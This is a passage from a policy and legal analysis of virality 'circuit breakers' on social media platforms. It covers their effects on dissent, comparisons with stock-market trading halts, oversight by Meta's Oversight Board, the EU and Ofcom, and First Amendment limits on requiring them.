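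BSR doesn't give the real figures, but Instagram's practice of favouring original posts over reshared ones in stories offers a hint. According to the BBC's *Gaza conflict*, many pro-Palestinian messages were reshares, and Instagram admitted that its system had had a "bigger impact than expected" on some kinds of post. It denied targeting any viewpoint and said it would move towards treating original and reshared posts equally. This was a standing rule with no threshold, but it suggests that a campaign can depend on resharing more than everyday posts do.

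The review found "unintentional bias" at Meta, its term for policies that look neutral but affect some people differently. It found no intentional bias. Most of the evidence concerns removals. Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It remains unknown how much the limit on reshared posts reduced reach for people on either side.

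### Cases with other causes

A surge trigger doesn't seem to have been responsible for Facebook's treatment of the EndSARS protests in Nigeria, though the case often comes up in the same discussions. In October 2020 soldiers fired on unarmed demonstrators at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos who were protesting against a police unit, the Special Anti-Robbery Squad (SARS). Facebook then labelled posts and pictures of the shooting as false. ICIR's *Facebook apologises for flagging as false, images, posts from Lekki shootings* quotes the company's explanation that fact-checkers had correctly debunked a post about the SARS virus, and that Facebook's system had wrongly applied that verdict to posts about EndSARS.

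The label also reduced the posts' reach. Euronews' *Facebook admits to incorrectly labeling EndSARS content as misinformation* (2020) explains that Instagram hides labelled posts from its Explore page and makes them less visible in feeds. Facebook apologised but did not tell Euronews how many posts it had mislabelled. The case counts against suspicion pauses. Resemblance to a debunked claim is one of the markers Simpson and Conner suggested, and here it wrongly flagged evidence of a shooting.

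In August 2025 TikTok suspended live video in Indonesia during violent protests. The Jakarta Post's *TikTok says live feature temporarily suspended in Indonesia over protests* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "voluntarily introduced additional safeguards", but this doesn't show whether officials had pressed for the suspension. The measure didn't depend on any post crossing a threshold. It was closer to a market-wide trading halt than to a limit on a single post, since nobody in the country could broadcast live, including witnesses and people inciting violence.

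Governments have also silenced critics by misusing formally neutral procedures. Ecuador's government, according to Keller's essay, sent bogus copyright notices to American platforms to get them to remove critical reporting and videos of police brutality. A government could similarly exploit a public surge trigger by buying fake interactions to trip it on critics' posts.

### TikTok in 2026

On 22 January 2026, TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture with mostly American investors. Users soon claimed that TikTok was suppressing videos criticizing President Trump and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and videos about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, who died in shootings in Minneapolis that month.

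Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), by eight academics including Margaret Roberts, compared posts on these subjects with posts containing the words "recipe" and "oscar". The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). On 25 January the number of posts on every subject fell almost to zero, and mentions of ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. That fits TikTok's account of a server outage. The academics add that they could have missed suppression of a few posts, or of anti-Trump posts if pro-Trump ones replaced them.

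In a later audit, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) looked for lasting differences by recording the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April. The accounts took opposing sides on ICE, Trump or Israel and Palestine. When the researchers pooled the hourly readings, one side's videos seemed to get significantly less reach (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰).

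This result was spurious. Hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical, so counting each one as independent evidence makes any difference look more certain than it is. When Ibrahim and Girmay shuffled the accounts' political labels at random, the test that pooled all the readings still found a significant gap 95% of the time. When they compared accounts instead of readings, the gap in reach disappeared.

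The audit is a reason for caution about claims of suppression, but it included too few accounts to rule out fairly large effects. The gap could still be wide enough that a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump one nearly three times out of four. The audit also provides little evidence about surge triggers, because its main test uses each account's median video, which would hardly change if a brake slowed only the account's few most successful posts. A second test compared individual videos and also found no significant gap, but it depended on the same small number of accounts. The researchers chose accounts they could find by searching for prominent voices, so the sample would not have included an unknown witness.

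In the same study, anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got clearly more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the other side, so a trigger that counts interactions would stop them after fewer views. For example, at invented rates of ten interactions per 100 views for one side and five for the other, the first side's videos would reach 100,000 interactions after a million views and the second's after two million. A neutral count could therefore fall harder on an opposition even when everyone has the same number of followers, though elsewhere the more engaged side might be the government's. A trigger that counts views instead would avoid this disparity.

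### When a brake protects dissidents

Bursts of attention can also hurt dissenters. A post that gives a protester's home address, or falsely accuses them of a crime, is most dangerous when it spreads fast. When rumours blamed left-wing activists for the Oregon wildfires of 2020, a pause on sharing them on the first day would have protected the activists. A pause would help most when a pile-on grows from one post, and less when thousands of people write their own abuse.

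States also manufacture bursts of posts. Powell (2016) reports a study in which King, Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media posts a year to distract people from actual or potential collective action. The posts appear under the names of apparently ordinary people and are meant to look like a viral outburst.

The circuit breakers proposed so far would mostly miss such floods, because they count reshares of a single post, and a flood consists of many separate posts, none of which need be popular. A trigger that monitored a whole topic could catch a flood, but it would also catch a real protest, which looks the same from the outside. The Chinese platforms in the study answer to the government, so circuit breakers could defend against these floods only on platforms outside the state's control.

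Supporters of brakes can also argue that review will release most protest posts quickly because they break no rule, and this may be true on an ordinary day. Review is likely to be slower during a crisis, when reviewers are busiest in the languages the protesters use. In May 2021, Meta's caseload rose to as much as ten times its usual level on peak days, and staff told BSR that the company didn't have enough reviewers who knew Arabic or Hebrew.

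A review queue can grow quickly. Suppose reviewers normally receive 80% of the posts they can handle. On a day with ten times the usual number, they receive eight days' worth of work and complete one. If they take posts in order, the last post of that day waits about a week. Releasing posts automatically after a short hold would avoid this delay.

### What would count as systematic

To prove that a circuit breaker falls systematically on dissent, researchers would need to know what share of rule-abiding posts it holds and how long it holds them, with both figures broken down by subject and by the size of the speaker's usual audience. A few wrongly held protest posts would not be enough, because any circuit breaker makes mistakes on every subject. The invented figures below show how either measure can mislead without the other. They assume that interest in a post halves every 12 hours, that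 holds begin three hours after publication and that all posts have audiences of the same size.

| | Protest posts by small accounts | News outlets' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that broke no rule | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Held by mistake | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |
| Length of each hold | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Audience lost by each held post | 58% | 5% |
| Audience lost by the whole group | 1.2% | 0.14% |

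The brake stops the outlets' posts more often, yet the protest posts lose about eight times as much of their audience.

Researchers would also have to decide what to hold constant. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend adjusting for account size, the age of the video and its language before attributing any gap to politics. Those adjustments are right for testing whether a platform treats similar accounts differently because of their views, but they would hide the harm Keller describes, which happens because dissenters tend to have small accounts. Comparing only posts with equally sudden growth would hide even more of it, since a surge trigger treats those posts alike by definition. A full test would report results with and without the adjustments.

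Someone independent would have to decide which posts count as dissent, and the comparison should cover several protests, including some that the platform's home government likes. Platforms have more than enough data. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 3,800 posts in each group if the posts are statistically independent, and somewhat more in practice because posts about the same event tend to have similar outcomes.

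No platform has published either figure for any brake. Political posts on Facebook fell more than posts generally around the 2020 election, but nobody has measured how much of that fall was dissent or how much was due to the circuit breaker. BSR came closest, because Meta let it examine internal data. It compared mistaken removals in Arabic and Hebrew, but without the country-level figures on how much content broke the rules, which a firm comparison would need. It published no equivalent comparison for the limit on reshared posts.

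It remains unproven that circuit breakers in general systematically suppress dissent. But if a trigger is set at a multiple of an account's usual reach, without a high minimum count, we can expect from the arithmetic alone that most of its mistakes will affect little-known speakers. A platform that wants to use such a trigger should have to show otherwise. A high fixed count doesn't have this built-in bias, and the case against it depends on figures that only platforms hold.

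## Who sets the thresholds and who can challenge them

A platform's employees can change a virality threshold in a day, and outsiders may learn about it years later from a leak. By contrast, American stock exchanges must make a public filing to change the threshold for a trading halt, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject or suspend the change.

### How market thresholds get approved

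The exchanges write the halt rules and file any change with the SEC. The SEC publishes the change, invites comments and checks whether it complies with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Among other things, the Act requires exchange rules to prevent manipulation and promote fair trading.

The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) records how the present thresholds, a pilot since 2012, became permanent. The New York Stock Exchange applied to make the change on 2 July 2021. In September the SEC opened formal proceedings because the proposal did not provide for continuing checks on whether the design still suited the market, or require the exchange to take part in tests. The exchange amended its proposal in February 2022, and the SEC approved it on 16 March. Nobody submitted a comment during the public consultation, so the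 improvements came from the SEC's own objections.

Under the amended rule, the exchanges have to send the SEC an analysis of any halt, with recommendations, within six months. They also have to review the rules when the market falls by 5%, which is too small a drop to halt trading. A platform could similarly check what happened to posts that almost reached its threshold.

The SEC was more cautious than the exchanges' working group about the trading halts of March 2020. It agreed that the halts worked as designed and seemed to have done no harm, but found the evidence that they calmed the market "not conclusive". This is a good argument for having someone other than a rule's owner judge its results, although the SEC approved the rule despite its doubts.

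Outside approval doesn't guarantee good thresholds. When the SEC approved the 350-point threshold in January 1997, it said it would work with the markets on a way to reconsider the thresholds at least once a year. The premature halt of October 1997 came only nine months later. Percentage thresholds followed, which the exchanges converted into points every quarter. Since 2012, they have recalculated the levels daily.

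Thresholds can also be slow to change. After the flash crash of May 2010, PLANSPONSOR reported that SEC staff would work with the markets and the futures regulator to recalibrate the market-wide halts, but the SEC didn't approve new thresholds until the end of May 2012. It moved much faster on single stocks. WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp* describes a new rule for stocks that moved 10% within five minutes, which the exchanges could start using about five weeks after the crash.

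Some rule changes take effect as soon as an exchange files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. Nasdaq filed one in March 2022 to keep the pilot rules in effect while the SEC finished its review.

The thresholds for trading halts are public, a statute limits what the exchanges may do, and every halt leads to a report. A trader would gain little from appealing against a single 15-minute halt, which would be over before anyone could hear the case, so it is more important to be able to contest the rule itself.

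### Who decides inside a platform

Several Facebook executives took part in the 2020 discussions about the New York Post's laptop story, including those in charge of public policy and global affairs. People responsible for the company's relations with governments therefore helped decide how long a political story stayed demoted.

Facebook kept details of its emergency measures even from its research partners. Ten of the 27 researchers on the study by González-Bailón and colleagues worked at Meta, but the academic researchers asked for more information about the measures and did not receive it. Someone whose link the circuit breaker slowed had even less chance of finding out the threshold, let alone arguing that it was too low.

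Secrecy also makes it hard to judge a company's explanation when something goes wrong. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) describes how Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for hours on 17 October 2026, during a large early-voting push in the United States. Meta denied deliberate interference and blamed "mistakes". This explanation may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without a record of who or what made the decision.

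### The Oversight Board and the 2024 riots

Meta's Oversight Board has tried to reduce the company's discretion in emergencies. Its main case on this concerns the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024. False posts quickly described the killer as a Muslim asylum seeker, and people shared one of them more than six million times. The police disputed the rumours at noon the next day, but protests followed in 28 cities and towns, and many turned violent.

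Meta has had a Crisis Policy Protocol, its plan for emergencies, since 2022. During the UK riots, it did not use the protocol to designate the whole country a temporary high-risk location until 6 August, the day before the riots ended. This designation allows extra restrictions on posts. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), a ruling on three posts from that week, the Oversight Board found that Meta had acted too late.

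The Board traced part of the delay to Meta's rules for starting the protocol, which listed conditions that might or might not lead to activation. It recommended that Meta choose core criteria that would trigger the protocol immediately once met. It also wanted Meta to keep reassessing during a crisis whether the measures were still appropriate. It did not suggest any numbers, and it set no other test for ending the measures. In the UK, the high-risk designation lasted until 20 August, almost two weeks after the riots.

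A circuit breaker that counted each post's interactions would probably not have helped with the three posts in the ruling. According to the Board, one had fewer than 1,000 views and the others had more than 1,000, with fewer than 50 comments each. One called for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived. In a riot, a post like that can be dangerous even with a small audience, so the trigger for crisis measures has to be based on something broader, such as all the posts about an event.

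The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post. Meta must respond to the Board's general recommendations but does not have to adopt them. *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), which Meta updated with its response in June 2025, says the company was "assessing the feasibility" of changing the protocol. Meta wanted to balance quick responses against a consistent approach that could adapt as a crisis changed.

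Meta also revealed some of the signals in a separate framework that its operations staff use. The staff look at how much reports from users or regulators have increased, whether the normal detection tools can cope, and whether there are gaps in enforcement. Meta gave no thresholds for these signals, but it said the framework had influenced its response to the protests in Türkiye in March 2025, so these decisions can affect protest movements as well as riots. A signal based on user reports can also be manipulated, because a government's supporters could report protesters' posts in large numbers.

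Meta has some reason to be cautious about automatic activation. Criteria sensitive enough to respond to Southport on the first day might also respond to many violent crimes that aren't followed by riots. Meta could reduce the harm from false alarms by letting the criteria trigger only mild steps, such as assigning more reviewers, and requiring a recorded decision before it limits what people can share.

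### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that these companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security or public health. A company could choose to use a virality circuit breaker to reduce these risks. But harm to human rights is also a systemic risk, so the company would have to consider the circuit breaker's effect on lawful speech too.

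The duties can overlap with data protection law. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advises that platforms that identify systemic risks will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. That could apply to a trigger that compares each post with its author's usual reach.

Large platforms must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Researchers studying an election in Europe can therefore use the Act to seek the kind of information that Meta withheld about 2020. A company can object if disclosure would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets.

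Article 36 of the Act lets the Commission act in a crisis, defined as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health. The Commission can require the largest platforms to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take proportionate measures against it. It can do this only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators, and it has to publish the decision. The measures can last up to three months and can be extended once, by up to three more. The platform chooses the measures, so the Commission could demand action against viral falsehoods without setting a threshold itself.

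Article 17 may be the most useful part for users. It requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts a post, including by demoting it, because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Other articles then let the user complain to the platform or go to an outside dispute body. A brake based only on speed may fall outside Article 17, because the platform could argue that it slowed the post for spreading fast, without finding anything wrong with it, and so owed no explanation. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, but a platform could avoid the problem by promising in its own rules to give notice of every brake.

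None of these provisions contains a number like Goodman and Kornbluh's 100,000 interactions. China's 500-repost rule does contain one, but only for punishing authors.

### Britain's crisis plans and feed rule

In June 2026 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, published its final decision on emergency plans for platforms. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) covers large platforms with at least a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or threats, and smaller ones with a high risk. Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety and is very likely to have caused, or resulted from, a significant increase in illegal content or content harmful to children.

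Ofcom doesn't define "significant" with a number. Each platform chooses and monitors its own indicators, such as news reports, police information or a rise in complaints. Once a platform decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it should send in a response team as soon as reasonably practicable. Ofcom mentions staff review of trending and viral posts as one possible step. Emergency measures should end when the crisis does, or after 90 days at most.

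The platform then analyses how its plan worked and records the main decisions. It does not have to publish this analysis or send it to Ofcom, though Ofcom can ask for it. This requirement is much weaker than the one for the exchanges, which have to report every halt to the SEC, but it does create a document that an investigator could later request.

Several organisations wanted the plans to cover pandemics, natural disasters and misinformation. Ofcom replied that its powers extend only to illegal content and content harmful to children. A film like *Plandemic* would therefore probably fall outside the rules, however fast it spread. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom accepted that moderators working quickly in a crisis might make more mistakes, but still found the measures proportionate.

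The UK government laid Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) before Parliament on 18 June, and either House then had 40 days to reject them. According to a government memorandum, such measures aren't compulsory in themselves. A platform that follows them counts as complying with the law, while one that doesn't has to comply some other way.

Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, describes a separate proposal to keep individual posts out of recommendation feeds if there are signs that they may be illegal, until moderators decide that they are legal. This resembles Simpson and Conner's limit on recommendations, but suspicion alone triggers it, however slowly the post is spreading. As Smith describes it, the hold has no time limit, so a lawful post could stay out of feeds for as long as it waits for review.

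The version now before Parliament appears to be narrower. On 16 November 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) described it as protecting child users from suspected illegal content in feeds "while it is assessed". Murray, the minister responsible for online safety, laid this version before Parliament for another 40-day period. If neither House objects, it takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the final code, in January 2027 at the earliest.

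Ofcom reached a decision on the crisis plans 22 months after the Southport riots, even though it had sped up the work. It told a parliamentary committee that it has to consult, gather good evidence, respect human rights law and hear from the companies (quoted in Smith 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). Smith thinks this kind of delay is hard to avoid when a law leaves so much to a regulator. The steps Ofcom listed also let people object before a rule applies to them.

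### Pressure without a formal order

Governments can influence a platform's thresholds without passing a law. In the 2024 letter in which he regretted demoting the laptop story, Zuckerberg also wrote that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta in 2021 to remove some posts about Covid-19. He called the pressure wrong but accepted that the decisions were Meta's. When a company gives in to a private request, users have no order to challenge in court and may never learn about it.

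Public pressure on platforms is easier to examine than private pressure. Ofcom (2026) announced in May that, after its public call for action, Snap, Meta and Roblox would adopt stronger measures against grooming. It also stepped up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube, which had not explained how they would make their feeds safe for children. Few people would object to protecting children, but a regulator could use the same method to get platforms to lower a virality threshold without the consultation that a formal rule would need.

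Pressure can be much milder than that. According to Rutgers, Senator Chris Coons asked witnesses at a Senate hearing on social media algorithms to comment on Goodman's circuit breaker. Companies questioned at a public hearing are free to disagree, and anyone can read their answers.

Ofcom's crisis measures give the state two ways to influence a platform's decision. A minister who has reasonable grounds to see a threat to public health, public safety or national security can direct Ofcom to make platforms state publicly how they are responding. The resulting notice doesn't order a platform to restrict anything, but the platform has to consider it when deciding whether there is a crisis. Large platforms also have to give the police a dedicated way to contact them during a crisis.

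Both channels could be valuable. In Southport, the police knew that the rumours about the attacker were false before most people did. But if a crisis begins with a video of police violence, the police are a party to the dispute and would have a direct channel to the company that decides how far the video spreads. Ofcom suggests that platforms could record their contacts with government in their analysis afterwards. It would be better to require this, and to publish the record once any police investigation has ended.

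### Company, industry body, regulator or users?

The table compares who might set a virality threshold. The speeds are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Who sets it | Expertise | Independence | Main risk of capture | Time to change a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Best data and engineers | Low | Its own revenue and political interests | Hours or days |
| An industry body | Good if members share data | Moderate | Its largest members | Weeks or months |
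| A regulator | Depends on access to company data | High from companies, lower from ministers | The government, or the industry | Months or years |
| Users | Know what they want to see, but not how a post is spreading | High | Organised groups, if users vote | Immediate for a person's own feed |

Companies' expertise gives them a strong case for setting thresholds. Goodman and Kornbluh had to base their number on public pages, while Facebook could have used every post. Facebook could also adjust quickly, as it did when it lowered its circuit breaker's threshold two weeks after switching the breaker on. But a company that sets its own threshold also judges whether it was a mistake, and the laptop story shows how worries about leaks and politics can affect that judgement.

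An industry body, like the one DiResta proposed in 2017, could compare results across platforms and notice when a hoax moves from one to another. Its largest members would probably supply most of the money and data, so it might choose rules that suit them. For instance, Meta could meet a requirement for round-the-clock review in 50 languages far more easily than a small rival could.

A regulator can demand data and has less to gain from a popular post, but it has other interests. Since April 2026, Ofcom has had to consider economic growth in its online safety work, and ministers can direct it in some circumstances. Political influence is more dangerous here than in the stock market, because a government may care a great deal about which protest video stops spreading but usually has no stake in which company's shares stop trading for five minutes.

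Users could set thresholds for themselves if platforms offered a setting that hides fast-spreading posts until someone has checked them. This would interfere least with other people's choices, and it might slow posts considerably even if few people used it. Suppose each reshare of a post normally leads to two more, and a tenth of users, with typical sharing habits, turn the setting on. The average falls to 1.8, and the tenth round of sharing contains about 357 reshares instead of 1,024. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who choose such a setting may already be the least likely to pass on rumours. A vote on one threshold for everybody would be riskier, since a majority could choose a trigger that mainly slowed people it disliked.

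A combination seems better than any of the four alone, and stock markets already use one. Platforms could propose thresholds, because they have the data, and an outside body with access to the same data could approve them and review the results. That body should have no power over individual posts and should not take directions from ministers.

Slow approval would then be less of a problem than the record of regulators suggests, because a circuit breaker's threshold can usually change slowly even though the breaker itself has to act quickly. The SEC took months to approve a rule that halted trading within a second of the opening on 16 March 2020. In an emergency, a platform could use a process like the exchanges' fast route, under which a change takes effect at once and is visible to the public, and the outside body has 60 days to suspend it. Facebook could still have lowered its threshold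 11 days before the 2020 election, but it would have had to disclose the change.

### What a fair procedure would publish

A fair procedure has to let users find out why a platform slowed their post and object to the decision. It also has to let outsiders check whether mistakes fall mainly on one group. The table lists what a platform would need to publish, along with the nearest existing practice.

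| Item | What the platform would publish | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The measure, the threshold or its range, and every change | Daily halt levels for the S&P 500 |
| Maximum hold | The time after which the brake ends automatically | The fixed closing time of a trading halt's pause |
| Notice | What every affected user is told, and how soon | TikTok's notices that a video is ineligible for recommendation |
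| Appeal | Who decides, how long it takes and how often users win | TikTok's appeals against those decisions |
| Log of uses | Every brake, with its length, outcome, and the post's language and subject | The exchanges' report after each halt |
| Outside audit | The auditor's findings, including error rates | Independent audits under the Digital Services Act |

The maximum length of a hold matters most to the user, because it limits the damage even when everything else fails. It also determines how useful an appeal can be. If a hold lasts six hours and appeals take a day, a successful appeal comes too late to shorten the hold. With a one-hour hold, an appeal would rarely help the post in question, but repeated successful appeals could show that a trigger was catching the wrong posts. For longer holds, the platform should decide the appeal before the hold ends or release the post.

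A notice should state which brake applies, when it started and when it will end at the latest, and make clear that the platform hasn't judged the post false. Some platforms will want to omit the notice because it may prompt supporters to share copies, but they should have to show that notices do more harm than secrecy.

For each use of the brake, a log could give the time, the value of the measure when the brake started, the type of account, the outcome and any contact with a government, without reproducing the post. Categories with very few entries might identify someone, so a platform could combine them in the public version and give the auditor the full one. To find out whether a trigger affects dissent most, the auditor would also need a sample of posts that did not trigger the brake.

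Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay for their own audits, as companies do for audits of their accounts. An auditor that wants to keep the client may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing error rate. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the platform, or let researchers repeat the main calculations.

### Would published thresholds be easier to evade?

Meta withheld details on the grounds that people could use them to get round its measures. This is a stronger objection for social media posts than for stock trading. The level at which a fall in the S&P 500 halts trading is public, but hardly anyone could keep the index just above it. On a platform, a user can split a video into twenty uploads so that each stays below the threshold. If a platform published the exact words or account features that its software treats as suspicious, people who spread hoaxes for a living would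 adapt within days.

But the objection applies to only one of the six items in the table, the trigger. Knowing that a hold ends after six hours, or that users can appeal, does little to help anyone evade it. An annual log and an audit wouldn't help much either if they left out the software's markers. Even for the trigger, a platform could publish the measure and a range, choose the exact threshold at random, and show the precise settings to an auditor in confidence. Meta has already offered to show the Oversight Board some of its crisis guidance for reviewers in confidence.

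Persistent attackers can find a secret threshold by testing, so secrecy hides it mainly from ordinary users. Secrecy should also become less necessary once a circuit breaker is no longer in use. Facebook's had been off for four years when González-Bailón and colleagues published their study in December 2024. Meta might have wanted to use something similar again, which could justify withholding a few technical details. It is much harder to see how a hoaxer would have benefited from learning how many links the circuit breaker slowed, or how many of them were accurate.

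## What free speech law allows a government to require

When Facebook slowed some links in October 2020, nobody could sue it under the First Amendment, which restrains governments and not private companies. A statute ordering Facebook to slow the same links would be government action, so people whose posts it affected could challenge it. The conservative commentator Dennis Prager accused YouTube of disfavouring his videos, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected his claim because YouTube is not part of the government. Keller observes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Prager would not have faced that obstacle if a law had caused the same harm.

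American law also protects a platform's choice to use a circuit breaker. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to its main feed. A state would therefore find it hard either to require circuit breakers or to ban them. The Florida case continues. According to Masnick, the trial judge refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial, but again treated moderation as protected.

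### A hypothetical statute

Suppose a legislature passes a law using Goodman and Kornbluh's numbers. Once a post has received 100,000 interactions within 12 hours, a large platform may not recommend it until someone has reviewed it. Followers can still see and reshare the post, and anyone can search for it. The law doesn't say who reviews the post, by what standard or how quickly.

An American court would first ask whether a law requiring circuit breakers is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of subject or viewpoint. If it isn't, the court applies strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. A content-neutral limit on the time, place or manner of speech faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a significant interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and it must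 leave ample other ways to communicate.

Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that much online friction belongs with bans on megaphones at night, in the category of speech restrictions that courts review more leniently. They think a government could plausibly require limits on forwarding like WhatsApp's, triggered by the number of forwards.

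Goodman has been less optimistic. Frischmann and Benesch cite her view that courts would probably reject the measures in the proposed Nudge Act, a Senate bill on prompts and other friction that applies regardless of a post's content.

### Loudspeakers and the neutral trigger

The closest precedent is Kovacs v. Cooper (1949), a case about sound trucks. Trenton, New Jersey, banned vehicles with sound amplifiers that emitted "loud and raucous noises", and convicted Charles Kovacs of using one to comment on a labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The law review article *Amplified Speech* quotes the Court's view that sound trucks' ability to reach more people at less cost was "not enough to call forth constitutional protection" when speakers had other easy means of publicity.

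Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that nobody had proved Kovacs's truck was loud and raucous, so the Court had in effect approved a ban on all amplifiers. He thought such a ban would favour people with access to newspapers and other established media. Keller's worry about who loses from surge triggers is a modern version of this objection. She acknowledges that the Court's indifference in 1949 is a bad sign for users who make the same argument now. Unequal effects alone don't usually make an American law content-based.

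But even Black accepted that a city could reasonably limit an amplifier's volume or hours of use, and a published limit on recommendations looks more like a volume limit than a ban. Justice Wiley Rutledge, also dissenting, complained that the majority could not agree on what Kovacs had done wrong, and a statute that never defines "reviewed" is open to the same complaint.

A better objection to the comparison is that a sound truck disturbs people whatever it broadcasts, whereas a popular post does harm only if something is wrong with what it says. The city could explain its rule by pointing to noise and traffic, but it is difficult to explain the hypothetical statute without mentioning falsehood.

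In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's rules on signs. Under Reed, a law is content-based if its wording treats speech differently because of its topic or message, or if its wording is neutral but the government's purpose depends on what people say. The wording of the statute's trigger is neutral, since it counts 100,000 interactions with a recipe the same as 100,000 with a conspiracy theory. The statute's purpose is less clearly neutral. Frischmann and Benesch name slowing false information as a substantial government interest, but a legislature that gave this reason would be justifying the law by the content of posts. They also concede that special triggers raise more doubts about neutrality than friction that is always on.

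The statute's defenders could reply that it slows true and false posts equally, and that giving people time to check a post isn't the same as disagreeing with it. I expect this reply to work only if the legislators' own statements were consistent with it. If the sponsors spent the debate attacking vaccine sceptics, their speeches would be evidence against the law.

### Does the rule serve an important enough interest?

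In Moody, the Supreme Court said a state can't rely on an interest in "improving, or better balancing, the marketplace of ideas". Public safety and public health are stronger interests, but the government must still show that the danger is real and that the law would reduce it directly and materially, a requirement the Court set in a 1994 case about cable television.

The available evidence would make this difficult. No study has isolated the effect of Facebook's circuit breaker, and the Facebook data from 2020 suggest that the statute would stop many harmless posts and miss most false ones. A government could still point to cases such as the hydroxychloroquine video. A court might accept that a few very large hoaxes cause most of the harm, but it would want evidence that stopping them early works.

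Intermediate scrutiny doesn't demand the least restrictive option, but a content-neutral law can still fail it. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Court agreed that a Massachusetts rule keeping people 35 feet from abortion clinic entrances was content-neutral, but struck it down because the state had not shown that measures burdening less speech would fail. A platform could argue that the legislature should have tried a prompt or a one-hour pause before an open-ended hold. The government would also have to justify the specific number it chose. Frischmann and Benesch note that a court might ask why the mandatory delay in their own example is five seconds rather than two.

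A legislature could catch fewer harmless posts by limiting the statute to false claims about health or voting, but that would make the statute content-based and subject it to strict scrutiny. Frischmann and Benesch describe a similar problem in Springfield, Illinois, where a federal appeals court reluctantly struck down a limit on begging. The court noted that the distinctions it had to condemn seemed to be "efforts to make the ordinance less restrictive". American law can thus lead a legislature to restrict more posts than it wants to.

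The statute does fairly well at preserving other ways to communicate, since it leaves up the post and all its reshares. In Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989), which upheld New York's control of the sound system at concerts in Central Park, the Court said a smaller potential audience was "of no consequence" as long as other adequate means remained. But recommendations may be the only realistic way for a speaker with 50 followers to reach the public. Keller points to Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), in which the Court rejected the argument that people barred from popular social media sites could simply speak elsewhere on the internet.

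### Is there a right to an audience of millions?

*Amplified Speech* argues that people need some audience to develop their views and take part in politics, but that beyond a certain size extra listeners add little to either. It concludes that the right to reach millions rests mainly on its value to listeners, and that the state may limit it to protect democratic debate. The article puts the threshold for mass amplification in the United States at roughly a few million people. If one view in 50 leads to an interaction, a post reaches the statute's trigger after five million views, so the statute would apply at about that level.

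Under current law, courts readily uphold limits on loudspeakers, which reach hundreds of people, but apply strict scrutiny to limits on election advertising, which reaches millions. The article argues that this is backwards. Its proposed remedy became harder to defend after Moody, in which the Court distrusted a law that was also meant to improve debate.

The article's own standard also creates a problem for surge triggers, because it holds that good debate requires "mobility", a realistic chance for an idea to move from obscurity to prominence. A post that suddenly reaches 100,000 interactions may be making that move. A short pause would hardly affect its chance of doing so, but an indefinite hold could eliminate it.

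### The review and prior restraint

The hold starts when a post reaches a numerical threshold, and a person has to read the post before ending it. That reading doesn't by itself make the law content-based, which depends on whether the post's message determines the outcome. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), the Supreme Court held that an ordinance with different rules for signs on and off a business's premises was content-neutral, even though an inspector might have to read a sign to tell which rules applied.

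A law that lets a government official decide whether a post is true is clearly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a plurality rejected the idea that falsity alone puts speech outside the First Amendment. Requiring official approval would also resemble a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially hostile to such rules.

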